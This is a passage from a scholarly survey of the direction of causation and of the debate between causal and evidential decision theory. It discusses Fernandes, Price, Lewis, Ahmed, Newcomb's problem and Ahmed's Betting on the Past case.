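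Fernandes thinks this pattern holds generally, with decisions giving evidence about the past only through observations, beliefs, desires and other states that are part of the agent's deliberation. A predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem would be an exception, but she argues that her account has to explain the direction of causation only in situations people actually face. Others question whether deliberation removes the evidence even in the medical cases.

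Fernandes also claims to explain why anyone should care about causation. On her account, people who know what causes what know which decisions would be good evidence that they will get what they want. She argues that Woodward cannot offer this explanation, because he defines control and causation in the same terms. She also thinks Lewis gives rules for working out what would have happened without explaining why dependence under those rules should guide a choice. A causal decision theorist may answer that good evidence of success is not what an agent needs, since in Newcomb's problem taking one box is excellent evidence of getting a million dollars but does not cause it. Fernandes's explanation is therefore most convincing in ordinary cases, where evidential and causal decision theory agree.

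Fernandes and Price also disagree about how far causation depends on agents. Price (2005) ties causal concepts to the viewpoint of someone deliberating and explains them through that person's degrees of belief. Fernandes uses more objective relations of evidence, so that puddles are evidence of rain whatever anyone believes. Tod, too, should stop relying on Tamsin's choice that morning, although he is not the one deciding. Fernandes connects causal relations to deliberation without claiming that deliberation is more fundamental, and she allows that causation might be a basic feature of the world.

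### Does the explanation assume its conclusion?

Deliberation seems to cause decisions. If so, the premise that deliberation comes before decision looks like another case of a cause preceding its effect, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

Price and Weslake reply that the premise concerns only which of the two comes first, and that they can describe deliberation in terms of what the agent believes. An agent who already has causal concepts will think of her deliberation as causing her act, but she does not need those concepts to deliberate. Fernandes objects that Price has not always kept to this. In earlier papers, Price says that a smoker's deliberation provides an alternative causal explanation of her smoking, and that this is why her act stops being evidence of the gene. He also takes the order of deliberation and decision for granted.

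Fernandes uses memory to explain that order. An agent can't deliberate about what she will decide if she is already certain of it. She remembers the decisions she has just made, so she can't deliberate about them, but she has nothing like a memory of her future decisions. Tamsin may be certain that she will leave the flat within two minutes, but that certainty depends on her present plans and habits, whereas her memory of walking down the hall a minute ago doesn't depend on anything she is about to decide. She also couldn't deliberate about a decision she has forgotten, because her thinking now would have no bearing on what she decided then.

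This removes the most obvious circularity. A critic could still ask why decisions are connected to the past only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and the natural answer is that the past causes those beliefs and desires, which then cause the decision. Fernandes accepts that evidence may have causal explanations but thinks people can understand what is evidence for what without knowing those explanations. This is a reasonable reply for someone whose main aim is not to reduce causation, but it would be less help to an agency theorist who wanted to explain causation in entirely non-causal terms.

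### The low-entropy past

People have memories and other records of the past but not of the future. The usual explanation involves entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with the way something looks on a large scale. Most arrangements of a half-melted ice cube in a warm room lead to a puddle, which is why the ice melts. But the same statistics, applied backwards in time, imply that the cube was probably more melted earlier. To avoid this result, physicists also assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The philosopher David Albert calls one version of this assumption the Past Hypothesis.

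Albert and Barry Loewer use it to explain causal direction without starting from deliberation. They improve on an attempt by Lewis, who argued that events leave many traces afterwards and few beforehand, so changing the past would require removing all those traces. Adam Elga pointed out that the traces and the laws of motion are not enough to establish what the past was like, because most microscopic arrangements that contain today's traces would have arisen by a strange coincidence from a more disordered state.

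As Fernandes describes Albert's procedure, someone who wants to know what would happen if she tipped a glass of water imagines the smallest change to the present that would tip it. She keeps the laws and the Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a low-entropy state, and works out what the past and future would then be like. The water spills in the future. The past stays the same on a large scale, because present records and the low-entropy beginning together allow little difference in it.

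Mathias Frisch objects that records do not cover everything. Suppose a gas began in either the left or the right half of a container and has since spread evenly through both. The arrangements that came from the left may now differ only slightly from those that came from the right, so a small change today could imply a different beginning. Albert and Loewer consider a similar objection about an Atlantis that sank without trace, and reply that nobody controls the past in a way she could not know about.

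Fernandes replies with the example of an expert who reliably swats flies while a small device records where they are. If the expert had not swatted, the fly would have been somewhere else a moment earlier, and she could use the recording to check. Loewer's version rules out this case by stipulating that decisions are independent of earlier large-scale conditions but not of later ones. Fernandes thinks this assumes the asymmetry he wants to explain. Her own solution, as with Tamsin, is that either the expert already has evidence of where the fly was or the expert's decision is not evidence of it.

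Price and Weslake doubt that a low-entropy beginning could explain the asymmetry of deliberation. If God announced that the universe must end, some fifteen billion years from now, in a state with entropy as low as it had at the beginning, nobody would give up trying to influence next week. By the same reasoning, they argue, a low-entropy beginning cannot explain why it is absurd to try to influence last week. But the example leaves our memories as they are, and a defender of the entropy account can say that we have those memories only because entropy was low in the past.

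Price and Weslake can accept this. They allow that the low-entropy past may explain why there are deliberators like us, just as it may explain why there are creatures who distinguish left from right. It does not follow that the meaning of "left" involves entropy. In Fernandes's account, the low-entropy past makes records possible, records explain why people deliberate before deciding, and that order explains why decisions are not evidence about the past. She needs less from physics than Albert and Loewer do, because she only has to show that records require a low-entropy beginning, not that such a beginning is enough to make inferences about the past reliable.

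Entropy can therefore supply the physical basis of the deliberative account. The two compete only if entropy is also supposed to make one event the cause and the other the effect. Papineau's *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities* defends a related physical view against Price. It starts from the "fork asymmetry", roughly that correlated events tend to share a common cause but need not share a common effect, and uses this asymmetry to explain agency rather than explaining it by agency.

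### Agents who face the other way

Price imagines reversed agents, for whom entropy grows towards our past. What they could find out before choosing would lie in our future, so they would treat our future as fixed and our past as open to influence. Price holds that neither they nor we would be mistaken about which events are causes. Someone who identifies causal direction with the growth of entropy can say instead that the reversed agents are right about their own region and that we would be wrong to impose our direction on it. According to *The fate of causal structure under time reversal*, however, reversing the order of events in time would not reverse their causal relations.

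Fernandes allows that creatures with reversed memories could properly deliberate about the past. Her account refers to "an agent" without specifying whether the agent remembers the past or the future. It therefore seems to need a restriction to agents like us, or to a given region, to avoid counting the same event as both cause and effect.

Dummett's example of intelligent trees can support the physical view. He imagined them watching an apple roll along the ground, gather speed and leap onto a branch. They could not explain this by earlier events and would have to explain it by later ones. Dummett concluded that the asymmetry is objective and would be apparent even to beings that could not act. But he also thought that our full concept of a cause depends on action, so Price can accept that the trees would have a thinner concept, based on explanation.

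Price and Weslake agree that the growth of entropy is a real asymmetry. They doubt that it is the asymmetry of causation, partly because it belongs to large collections of particles, while people apply the direction of causation to single particles too. When a photon passes through two polarisers, physicists assume that its state in between depends on the polariser it has already passed and not on the one ahead. We could expect deliberators who ignore the difference between large and small things to make this assumption. That doesn't show that the assumption is true of the photon, and someone who identifies causal direction with entropy can say that it is only a habit carried over from larger things.

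## Price's proposal that causal and evidential decision theory agree

Price thinks that causal judgements come from what acts are evidence for while people are deciding. In his 2012 *Philosophical Review* paper on supernatural evidence, he concludes that causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) should therefore differ little. He calls this view EviCausalism. On this view, as in CDT, the smoking gene is no reason to give up smoking, and, as in EDT, anyone facing a predictor who truly sees the future should take one box.

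### Coco's chocolate

Price started out defending EDT. In *Against causal decision theory* (1986), and again in 1991, he discussed medical Newcomb problems, in which EDT seems to tell people to give up harmless pleasures. His 1991 example was Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors have discovered that chocolate does not cause migraines. An earlier bodily state causes both the craving and the migraine, so giving up chocolate would not prevent Coco's migraines.

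*Egan and Agents*, a later discussion of Price's defence, puts numbers on the case. A migraine is worth −100 to Coco and eating chocolate is worth 1. He is 90% likely to be in the pre-migraine state if he eats chocolate and 20% likely if he doesn't, and the state always leads to a migraine. Then

V(eat) = 0.9 × (−100) + 1 = −89

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) = −20,

so EDT seems to tell him to abstain.

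Price replied that Coco is using the wrong figure. The 20% comes from a population that includes people who never wanted chocolate, but Coco wants it and would abstain only to avoid the bad news. A rational agent takes all her evidence into account, and Coco's evidence includes his reason for abstaining. He therefore needs the probability that he is in the pre-migraine state given that he abstains for that reason, and he has no idea what it is. Price concluded that Coco should ignore the correlation, which leaves only the pleasure of eating chocolate to consider.

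Price extended this defence in 1991 to misleading correlations such as the barometer's. In 1993 he credited Ramsey with the idea that agents treat their free acts as probabilistically independent of everything except those acts' effects. He suggested reading this in reverse, so that an act's effects are whatever an agent should treat as depending on it while she deliberates. On this reading, EDT no longer needs protection from causal counterexamples, because it is part of the account of what causes are.

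The change also fills a gap in the 1986 argument. Suppose researchers studied people who abstain for the same reason as Coco and found that they too had fewer migraines. Coco would then know the missing figure and could no longer ignore it. On Price's later view, if the correlation really persisted for people in Coco's position, abstaining would be a way to prevent migraines.

### Chance as an expert

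The 2012 paper takes its model from the theory of chance. Lewis's Principal Principle says that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally have the same degree of confidence that it will happen. He made an exception for "inadmissible evidence", such as a crystal ball's report that a fair coin will land tails. Someone who trusts the crystal ball should expect tails, even though Lewis would still say that the chance of tails is one half.

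Ned Hall removed the exception by changing the account of chance. He compared chance to an expert whose opinions everyone should adopt. Some experts earn that status by knowing a great deal, and others by judging well what a piece of evidence shows. Hall thought chance is like the second kind, which he called an "analyst-expert". An analyst who learned what the crystal ball showed would be nearly certain of tails, so the chance of tails given that evidence is close to 1. On this view, chance cannot conflict with reasonable belief, because guiding reasonable belief is part of what chance is.

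Lewis and Hall disagree about what to call the chance of tails, but they agree about how to bet. Price argues the same about causation. He says that people can keep their usual notion of a cause in Newcomb's problem or revise it, but that they should take one box either way.

Price moves from chance to causation by imagining that a fair coin, tossed after the agent chooses, determines whether the opaque box holds the million, and that a crystal ball links the toss to her choice. On Hall's view, taking one box raises the chance of the million. If causing something involves raising its chance, then taking one box is a cause of the million. The payoffs and probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's original problem, which Price proposes to treat the same way.

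### Causal beliefs as expert advice

EviCausalism defines causal dependence in terms of an expert adviser. B is causally dependent on A just in case the expert would take

P(B|A) ≠ P(B)

when working out the evidential value, V, of bringing about A for an agent who cares whether B happens. The expert knows the relevant evidence and is good at judging what it shows. But she must judge it from the position of someone deciding whether to do A, which can differ from the position of an onlooker.

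As long as A is neither certain nor impossible, P(B|A) differs from P(B) exactly when it differs from P(B|not A). The test in the definition is therefore whether choosing A instead of not-A should change how strongly the agent expects B. Comparing P(B|A) with P(B|not A) is safer, because P(B) depends on how likely the agent is to do A, and Price doubts that a deliberating agent has any degree of belief about that.

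He sums up the relation between the two decision theories in a formula:

CDT = EDT + CP.

CP is the principle that an agent's causal beliefs should guide her credences (degrees of belief) in outcomes given her acts. The formula is modeled on one for chance, in which a decision theory that works directly with chances is equivalent to one that works with credences, plus the Principal Principle to set those credences.

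An agent uses EDT to decide how to act given her credences, and CP helps her get the right credences. Price thinks CDT is often more useful in practice because it does both jobs at once. He compares a causal belief to the information that the thing in the bushes is dangerous. It is also true that the thing is a large, hungry carnivore with sharp claws, but it is sometimes better not to have to work out what that implies.

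In the smoking gene case, an agent who applied the general cancer rates for smokers and non-smokers to her own decision would abstain. Price says she has made a mistaken inference, not a mistaken decision. Abstaining is the right choice given her credences, but those credences are wrong for someone in her position. An expert would tell her that her probability of cancer is 18.5% whether or not she smokes. Cancer is then causally independent of smoking by Price's definition. With that figure, EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

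Lewis had objected to defences of EDT that work only for fully rational agents, since decision theory should also guide people who don't know their own minds. Price replies, following Horwich, that people can criticise an act either as a bad choice given the agent's beliefs or as resting on bad beliefs. A theory of choice has to allow for bad beliefs and can leave correcting them to CP. This reply is convincing only if we can tell what the expert would say about smoking without first asking what smoking causes.

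### Letting a coin choose

Price's test is to imagine that a random device assigns people to one act or the other. A deliberating agent should take the correlation between act and outcome into account if it would survive this assignment, and otherwise ignore it. He chose the test because causal decision theorists accept its results. They agree that people assigned to abstain from smoking would have the gene just as often as people assigned to smoke. They can also agree that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a seer who knows what people will do even when a coin decides for them, the people assigned to take one box will end up richer.

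The table applies the test to three cases. The smoking case uses the earlier numbers, and the seer is right 99% of the time. In the last row, an ordinary predictor studies people's personalities and puts the million in half of the boxes.

| Case | People assigned one act | People assigned the other | EviCausalism's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking gene | Smoke: 18.5% get cancer | Abstain: 18.5% get cancer | Smoke |
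| Newcomb's problem with a true seer | One box: $990,000 on average | Both boxes: $11,000 on average | Take one box |
| Newcomb's problem with an ordinary predictor | One box: $500,000 on average | Both boxes: $501,000 on average | Take both boxes |

Price therefore isn't a one-boxer in every version of Newcomb's problem. A personality test might identify people who tend to take one box, but it can't predict a choice made by tossing a coin. He expects that any predictor whose powers are a "not-too-implausible" extension of what real predictors can do would fail to predict random choices. The more realistic the story, the more likely EviCausalism is to recommend taking both boxes.

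The test can go wrong because a hidden common cause might affect both the random device and the outcome, or the device itself might disturb the outcome. In Nozick's original version of the problem, the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone he expects to choose at random, so assigning people by coin would change the case. Price compares this to experimental science, where researchers also have to revise their conclusions when they find a flaw in the randomisation. He adds that EviCausalism is only the view that causal dependence and evidence for a deliberating agent go together, and that it can still be hard to find out where either exists.

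A more serious problem is that, by an evidentialist's standards, the test seems to give the wrong result for a very good ordinary predictor. Suppose the predictor has been right about 99% of the people who thought the problem over and chose for themselves. Price advises such people to take both boxes. Nearly everyone who follows this advice will leave with $1,000, while nearly everyone who ignores it will leave with $1 million. Price taunts two-boxers who face a seer with "Why ain't you rich?", but here a traditional evidentialist can use the same taunt against him.

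Price must say that the predictor's record gives the person choosing no evidence about the boxes, however good the evidence is for everyone else. He argues that any correlation that survives deliberation would also survive a random choice, because deciding to follow a coin is a kind of deliberation. But a correlation can hold for nearly everyone who deliberates and still fail for the few who toss coins, so Price needs a separate argument that deliberation removes the evidence. He mentions several candidates, including the "tickle defence", on which an agent already knows the desires through which a gene would influence her. He prefers to say that a deliberating agent has a special authority over her own acts, so she cannot treat them as events to predict.

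In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) imagine an evidentialist who looks ahead to a long series of cases and asks her opponent a slightly different question, "Why won'cha get rich?" In the smoking gene case, a causal decision theorist can answer that people who would otherwise smoke, but give it up to make cancer less probable, will have the gene and get cancer as often as smokers do, and will enjoy themselves less. The evidentialist can accept this answer and change her mind about smoking, as long as the explanation doesn't depend on a causal claim that she disputes.

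Price and Liu's 2018 question does not involve coins, but it seems to favour one-boxing more often than the 2012 test does. If the ordinary predictor is good at recognising people who will take one box for the sake of the million, people who adopt that policy will get rich. So when a highly accurate predictor reads personalities, taking one box appears to be right by the 2018 question, while taking both is right by the 2012 test. The smoking gene is different, because adopting a policy of abstaining does not cause anyone to lack the gene.

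*Egan and Agents* raises a further difficulty for Price with a case that Andy Egan invented. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and thinks he probably isn't one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose that getting rid of psychopaths and surviving is worth 20 to him, that dying is worth −100, and that leaving things as they are is worth 0. Suppose also that he is 5% confident that he is a psychopath, but would be 90% confident if he learned that he had pressed the button. Then

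V(press) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20 = −88

U(press) = 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 20 = 14.

According to EDT, Paul should not press the button, but according to CDT he should. Egan thinks pressing would be irrational, so EDT seems to do better here. But *Egan and Agents* points out that if Coco should ignore the correlation between chocolate and migraines, as Price's defence of EDT implies, then Paul should also ignore the correlation between pressing and being a psychopath. The random test gives the same result. If a coin made Paul press the button, his pressing would reveal nothing about him, so EviCausalism uses the 5% figure and agrees with CDT. By making EDT agree with CDT about medical cases, Price also gives up an intuitive advantage that EDT had over CDT.

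### What a one-boxer would have won

When one-boxers point to their winnings, causal decision theorists such as James Joyce reply that someone who finds the million must believe she would have found it whatever she did, and so would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes. Evidentialists usually accept Joyce's claim but deny that it makes her choice irrational. Price thinks they should not accept the claim.

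If EviCausalism is right about causal dependence, a seer's prediction depends causally on the choice. A one-boxer with $1 million can then say that if she had taken both boxes, the seer would have left the opaque box empty and she would have had only $1,000, so her choice made her $999,000 richer. The two-boxer would have had $1 million if she had taken one box, so on this account she is the one who made the costly mistake.

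A critic might call this "backtracking", or reasoning from a different act to different causes of that act. For example, someone might reason that if Tamsin had taken her umbrella, there must have been clouds earlier. Causal decision theorists usually exclude such reasoning because it doesn't show what taking the umbrella would achieve. Price says his claim is an ordinary causal one, since he regards the seer's prediction as an effect of the choice. He goes further than Terry Horgan, who argued in 1981 that people should act *as if* their choices could influence the prediction, without supposing that they really can.

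People usually judge what would have happened by holding the past fixed, and the money went into the box in the past. Price admits that this supports the two-boxer. But he says the story also supplies the kind of evidence people normally rely on when they conclude that they can bring something about. The agent believes she has a free choice, and the million is far more likely given one choice than the other. These two ways of recognising causes hardly ever conflict in everyday life, but they do in Newcomb's problem, and Price thinks this explains why people find the problem so hard to resolve.

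Nobody has to resolve the conflict as Price does. Someone who prefers to keep the past fixed can say that the choice does not cause the prediction. Price thinks she should then accept that this is an exceptional case in which rational choice does not follow causation, and take one box anyway. He rules out only keeping the ordinary notion of a cause while insisting that rational choice must always follow causes.

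### Whether the proposal only changes a word

Price expects readers to suspect a verbal trick. Calling the prediction an effect of the choice doesn't put any money in the box, and redescribing an irrational act doesn't make it rational. He can reply that his advice doesn't depend on the new description, because he gives the same advice to people who keep the old one. This answers the objection, but it also means that he cannot use the definition to argue for taking one box. He needs an independent reason to think that choice should follow the evidence when evidential and causal reasoning conflict.

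His formula does not supply one, because a two-boxer can accept it. She believes that her choice has no effect on what is in the boxes. If CP requires her to base her credences on that belief, she will give the million the same probability whichever act she considers. EDT then favours taking both boxes by $1,000, as CDT does.

She may hesitate to call these numbers credences, because she expects one-boxers to find the million. Price and Liu avoid this problem by defining conditional credences through an agent's dispositions to choose, so that the term favors neither side. They then divide CDT into a theory by Peter Fishburn, which represents such credences in terms of choices, and a principle about how causal beliefs should constrain them. Two-boxers hold that the principle has no exceptions, while Price and Liu hold that it either has exceptions or needs a different notion of causation.

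Price and Liu's main argument for this is a comparison with chance. Someone might trust a crystal ball that shows a fair coin landing tails, but still accept an even bet on heads because the coin is fair. Price and Liu know of nobody who defends this policy, and they think that two-boxers follow its causal equivalent. But two-boxers will consider the difference between the cases decisive, because everyone agrees that the person who bet on heads would have won by betting on tails, while the two-boxer believes that she would have been $1,000 poorer if she had taken one box. Price denies that she would have been poorer, but his denial relies on his account of causation, so the comparison with chance cannot persuade her to accept that account.

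Price also challenges two-boxers by adapting a demand from Lewis, who said that nobody should call a feature of the world "chance" without showing how knowledge of it could constrain rational belief. Price asks two-boxers to show in the same way why knowledge of causes should constrain choice. EviCausalism meets this challenge easily, because it defines causes by their bearing on choice. A two-boxer will say that she wants money and that taking both boxes gets her more of it. Price objects, following Horgan, that this just repeats the claim about what she would otherwise have won. But in arguing for taking one box, he repeatedly appeals to the probability of the million given each choice, and a two-boxer already denies that this probability should decide the matter. Price and Liu later turned the challenge into a dilemma, which they named after Dummett.

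### Control over beliefs and control over boxes

Causal decision theorists can also try to explain why one-boxing looks attractive. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, which discusses Price's proposal among others, Gallow suggests that people confuse control over their beliefs with control over the world. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two boxes, Lefty and Righty. A predictor put $100 in each box if he foresaw that she would take Lefty, and $10 in each if he foresaw that she would take Righty. She is certain that the prediction was correct.

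EDT values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so a follower of EDT would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. Gallow thinks this would be a waste of money. The agent's estimate of what the boxes contain changes as she leans towards one or the other, but their contents don't. A friend who could see $100 in each box would see her pay $90 to take Lefty when she could have taken $100 from Righty for free.

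Gallow also rejects the step from "this is a rational way to get B" to "this causes B". In a case from an unpublished paper by Roberts, Santa has left a toy for one of two siblings and a lump of coal for the other. An oracle who sees the future tells one sibling that the toy is in the gift she will put a sticker on. Roberts argues that putting the sticker on her own gift is a rational way for her to get the toy, and concludes that doing so causes Santa to have given it to her. Gallow assumes that this conclusion is false. EviCausalism appears to support Roberts, provided that the oracle would still have been right if a coin toss had determined where the sticker went.

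Price and Liu reply to the stipulation that the agent cannot affect what is in the boxes. They say that an author can stipulate that a story contains no unusual causation, in the ordinary sense of "causation", but must then explain why causation in that sense should guide choice when everyone agrees that ignoring it pays. This does not fully answer the point about the friend. If he tells the agent that there is $100 in each box, she can take Righty and prove the predictor wrong. She can be certain that the predictor is right only if she is also certain that nobody will tell her or that she won't use the information this way.

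Price sees a similar puzzle in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. He asks whether an agent who can see the million could believe both that the predictor is reliable and that she has a choice. EviCausalism treats this as the same puzzle as a case in which someone already knows the effect of an act she is still considering, and Price does not claim to solve it. His theory requires agents to see their own acts as uncaused while they deliberate. He accepts that this ties causation to free will, which will be a problem if there turn out to be causes but no free choices.

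## Causal and evidential decision theory without the agency theory

Neither traditional side in the Newcomb debate ties causation to free choice as Price does. David Lewis explained causation without mentioning choice, and then argued that people should choose according to what their acts would cause. Arif Ahmed also rejects the agency theory, but he thinks beliefs about causes should play no part in choosing.

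### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis explains causal dependence in terms of what would have happened if things had been different. Ahmed illustrates Lewis's method in *Causal Decision Theory is false* with Richard Nixon and the button on his washing machine. Suppose Nixon doesn't press it. To find out what would have happened if he had, we imagine worlds that match ours until just before he chooses. In each, a "small miracle" then occurs, perhaps the firing of one extra neuron, and he presses the button. After that, everything follows our laws of nature. If his clothes are ready an hour later in all these worlds, they would have been ready if he had pressed it. The method doesn't refer to deliberation, and because it keeps earlier events as they were, it implies that ordinary acts make no difference to the past.

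Lewis built his causal decision theory (CDT) of 1981 on dependency hypotheses, which specify in full how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend on what she does. His example was a cat called Bruce, whom he could brush, stroke or leave alone, and who might purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. On one hypothesis Bruce purrs loudly if brushed, softly if stroked and not at all if left alone. On another he doesn't purr whatever Lewis does. Each of the three acts could have any of three results, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses of this kind. An agent who doesn't know which is true divides her confidence among them and ranks each act by

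U(A) = Σ P(K) V(A&K),

where K ranges over the dependency hypotheses and V(A&K) is the value to her of doing A if K is true.

The formula handles the student who is 90% likely to pass her exam if she studies and 20% likely if she doesn't. One way to spread her confidence so that it fits those figures is this:

| Dependency hypothesis | Probability | Value of studying | Value of not studying |
|---|---|---|---|
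| She passes either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| She fails either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |
| She passes only if she studies | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |

Weighting each value by its probability gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, as before. She considered only the first two rows when she argued for not studying.

Lewis insists on P(K), the agent's plain confidence in K, and not on P(K|A), her confidence in K given that she does A. With the conditional probabilities the formula would become

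Σ P(K|A) V(A&K),

and this sum is just V(A), the evidential value. The value of learning that A is true is an average over the ways in which A might be true, weighted by how likely each of them is given A. In Newcomb's problem there are two dependency hypotheses that matter, one on which the million is in the opaque box whatever the agent does and one on which it isn't. If she weights the first by its probability given that she takes one box, which is 0.99, she gets back the $990,000 of evidential decision theory (EDT). Describing the states in causal terms therefore doesn't make a decision theory causal. The weights have to be unconditional too.

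Lewis's reason is that the agent has no influence over which dependency hypothesis is true. She may influence many of the things a hypothesis describes, but the hypothesis already specifies the extent and direction of that influence. If smoking damages a smoker's genes, for example, she didn't make smoking have that effect by lighting a cigarette. So when an act raises the probability of a favourable hypothesis, the agent gets good news but does nothing to make the hypothesis true.

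He put the complaint in general terms with a small good that the agent can take or leave, and a great evil that she can't affect. If the good is worth g and the evil costs e, EDT recommends declining the good whenever

P(evil|take) − P(evil|decline) > g/e.

In the smoking gene case the difference is about 0.24, which is greater than g/e, at only 1/10. Lewis thought recommending such a sacrifice was enough to refute the theory. He called the policy "managing the news" and compared an agent who follows it to an ostrich. Evidentialists who accept the tickle defence would reply that a smoker who knows her own desires should not use the general cancer rates.

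### The argument from dominance

Unconditional weights also guarantee that CDT respects dominance. Suppose that A is better than B on every dependency hypothesis. Then

U(A) − U(B) = Σ P(K) [V(A&K) − V(B&K)].

Every bracket is positive and no probability is negative, so the sum is positive however the agent divides her confidence among the hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, every bracket equals $1,000. The same result isn't guaranteed under EDT, which weights the values of A by P(K|A) and those of B by P(K|B). An act that is worse on every hypothesis can still have the higher expected value if the better hypotheses are more probable given that act.

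Lewis thought one-boxers are persuaded by an indicative conditional, "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire," and two-boxers by a counterfactual, "If I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both." He considered both true, but held that the counterfactual should guide choice because the million is either there or not, and the agent has no choice about whether she gets it.

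James Joyce's version of CDT, from 1999, does not require anyone to accept Lewis's analysis. It ranks acts by

U(A) = Σ P_causal(O|A) V(O),

where O ranges over outcomes. Causal decision theorists interpret this "causal probability" in several ways. According to Joyce, whom Price quotes, they agree that it should reflect the agent's judgements "about her ability to causally influence events in the world by doing A". If she believes that an outcome doesn't depend on her act, its causal probability is the same for every act open to her.

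Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of probability with a person who doesn't know how much money she has. If she supposes that she has *learned* that she owns a Rolex and not a Timex, the probability that she is rich goes up, because mostly rich people buy Rolexes. If she supposes that she *brings it about* that she owns the Rolex, the probability goes down, because buying it would leave her poorer. EDT evaluates acts using the first kind of supposition and CDT using the second.

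### Horgan's charge of circularity

In 1981 Terry Horgan argued that the two-boxer's counterfactual could not settle the matter, because people can evaluate a sentence such as "if I took both boxes, I would get the million as well" in two ways. They can hold the prediction fixed and let the predictor be wrong, or hold the predictor's accuracy fixed and let the prediction vary with the choice. The second way is backtracking. The two-boxer's claim that taking one box would lose her $1,000 is true on the first reading and false on the second.

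Horgan asked why someone making a decision should rely on the reading of "would" that holds the prediction fixed. The natural answer is that she would do better by taking both boxes whatever the prediction was, because the money is already in the box or not. This answer uses the same reading of "would", so it gives no new reason to anyone who doubts whether to hold the prediction fixed when choosing.

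Horgan argued for backtracking on the grounds that the agent is almost certain that the predictor will turn out to be right. If she takes both boxes, she will almost certainly find the opaque box empty, and the backtracking conditionals describe the situations she should expect to be in. A two-boxer will answer that this just assumes that choice should follow what she expects on learning her act. Horgan came to see the force of that answer, and in 1985 he published *Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate*. His objection to the two-boxer still shows that she can't defend her policy by pointing to what she would have won, though it doesn't show that the policy is wrong. A causal theory with backtracking conditionals isn't available as a compromise either, because it would no longer respect dominance and Lewis would not have called it causal.

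### Betting on the past

Ahmed wanted a case in which intuition isn't divided. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), his book-length defence of EDT, he calls one such case Betting on the Past, and *Causal Decision Theory is false* works through it in detail. The agent is a "soft determinist", who believes that the distant past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does, but that she still acts freely.

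A man offers her two bets on a proposition Q. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. Q is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand (Bet 1) | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower her hand (Bet 2) | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing she does now affects the state of the world 10 million years before Christ. On Lewis's method, if she were to do something other than what she actually does, the past would be the same and a small miracle would break the laws just before she moved. So Q doesn't depend on her act. Let q be her probability for Q. Then

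U(Bet 1) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(Bet 2) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10.

Bet 1 comes out $9 better, whatever q is. But she is certain that if she raises her hand, Q is false, and that if she lowers it, Q is true. Her conditional probabilities for Q are 0 and 1, which gives

V(Bet 1) = −$1

V(Bet 2) = $1.

She knows before she chooses that everyone who takes Bet 1 loses a dollar and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins one. Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2 and that CDT is therefore false.

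He makes the point again by changing the columns. In the worlds that a causal decision theorist considers, Bet 1 loses $1 if the laws of nature hold for the next few minutes and wins $10 if they don't. Bet 2 wins $1 if they hold and loses $10 if they don't. The agent is certain that they will hold, so CDT recommends betting against something she is certain of.

A defender of CDT might object that two of the four cells in the table are impossible. If determinism is true, nobody can raise her hand when Q is true. Ahmed agrees that this will never happen, but says that causal decision theorists can't leave the cell out. They ask what would happen if the agent did something else while the past stayed the same. An agent who is in fact going to lower her hand would win $10 if she raised it instead. Deleting the cell because her act rules it out means using the probability of Q given the act, as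 EDT does.

Another reply is that this is just Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. The structure is the same, but Ahmed finds two differences. First, many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor can't be wrong, whereas everybody he has asked, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", prefers Bet 2. Second, many sane people are soft determinists, but few believe that a supernatural being has predicted their choices.

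Causal decision theorists could say that determinism leaves the agent with no real choice, so their theory doesn't apply to her. Ahmed answers with a case that has probabilistic laws. Let R be a proposition about the distant past that she should think 20% likely if she raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Raising her hand pays $3 if R is true and costs $1 if it isn't. Lowering it pays $1 if R is true and costs $3 if it isn't. CDT favors raising, which leaves her $2 better off whether or not R is true. EDT favors lowering, because it values raising at 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20 and lowering at 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20. To reject this case too, a causal decision theorist would have to say that any evidence for laws like these is evidence that CDT doesn't apply to human beings.

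### What the agency theory would have to accept

Adopting the agency theory is the one way of saving CDT that Ahmed can't refute on its own terms. The correlation between the agent's hand and the state of the world in 10 million BC persists when we suppose that she controls her hand freely. Even if she tossed a coin to choose her bet, the past would have determined how the coin landed. An agency theorist can therefore say that Q depends causally on what she does. The causal probabilities of Q then become 0 and 1, and CDT recommends Bet 2. Price's EviCausalism leads to the same result.

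Ahmed thinks the agency theory needed here has unacceptable implications. He could tolerate one on which a few strange quantum experiments involve backward causation. But if determinism is true, this theory implies that every human act affects every past event that helped to determine it. Acts would cause their own causes, and no other kind of event would. He doubts that anyone who says this is still talking about causation.

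A general objection to explaining causation through agency underlies this. Ahmed suspects that our everyday concept of causation grew out of several needs. People needed to mark what they could manipulate, but also to make predictions, give explanations and pick out continuous processes, such as those in which some quantity is passed along unchanged. A theory built on just one of these needs will describe something tidier than the concept people have. This counts against the agency theory as an analysis of the word "cause", but much less against Price's later project of explaining why creatures like us think causally. Ahmed also admits that it would be dogmatic to rule on how far a theory of causation may depart from the everyday concept. He says that readers who can accept the consequence should instead conclude from his case that if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

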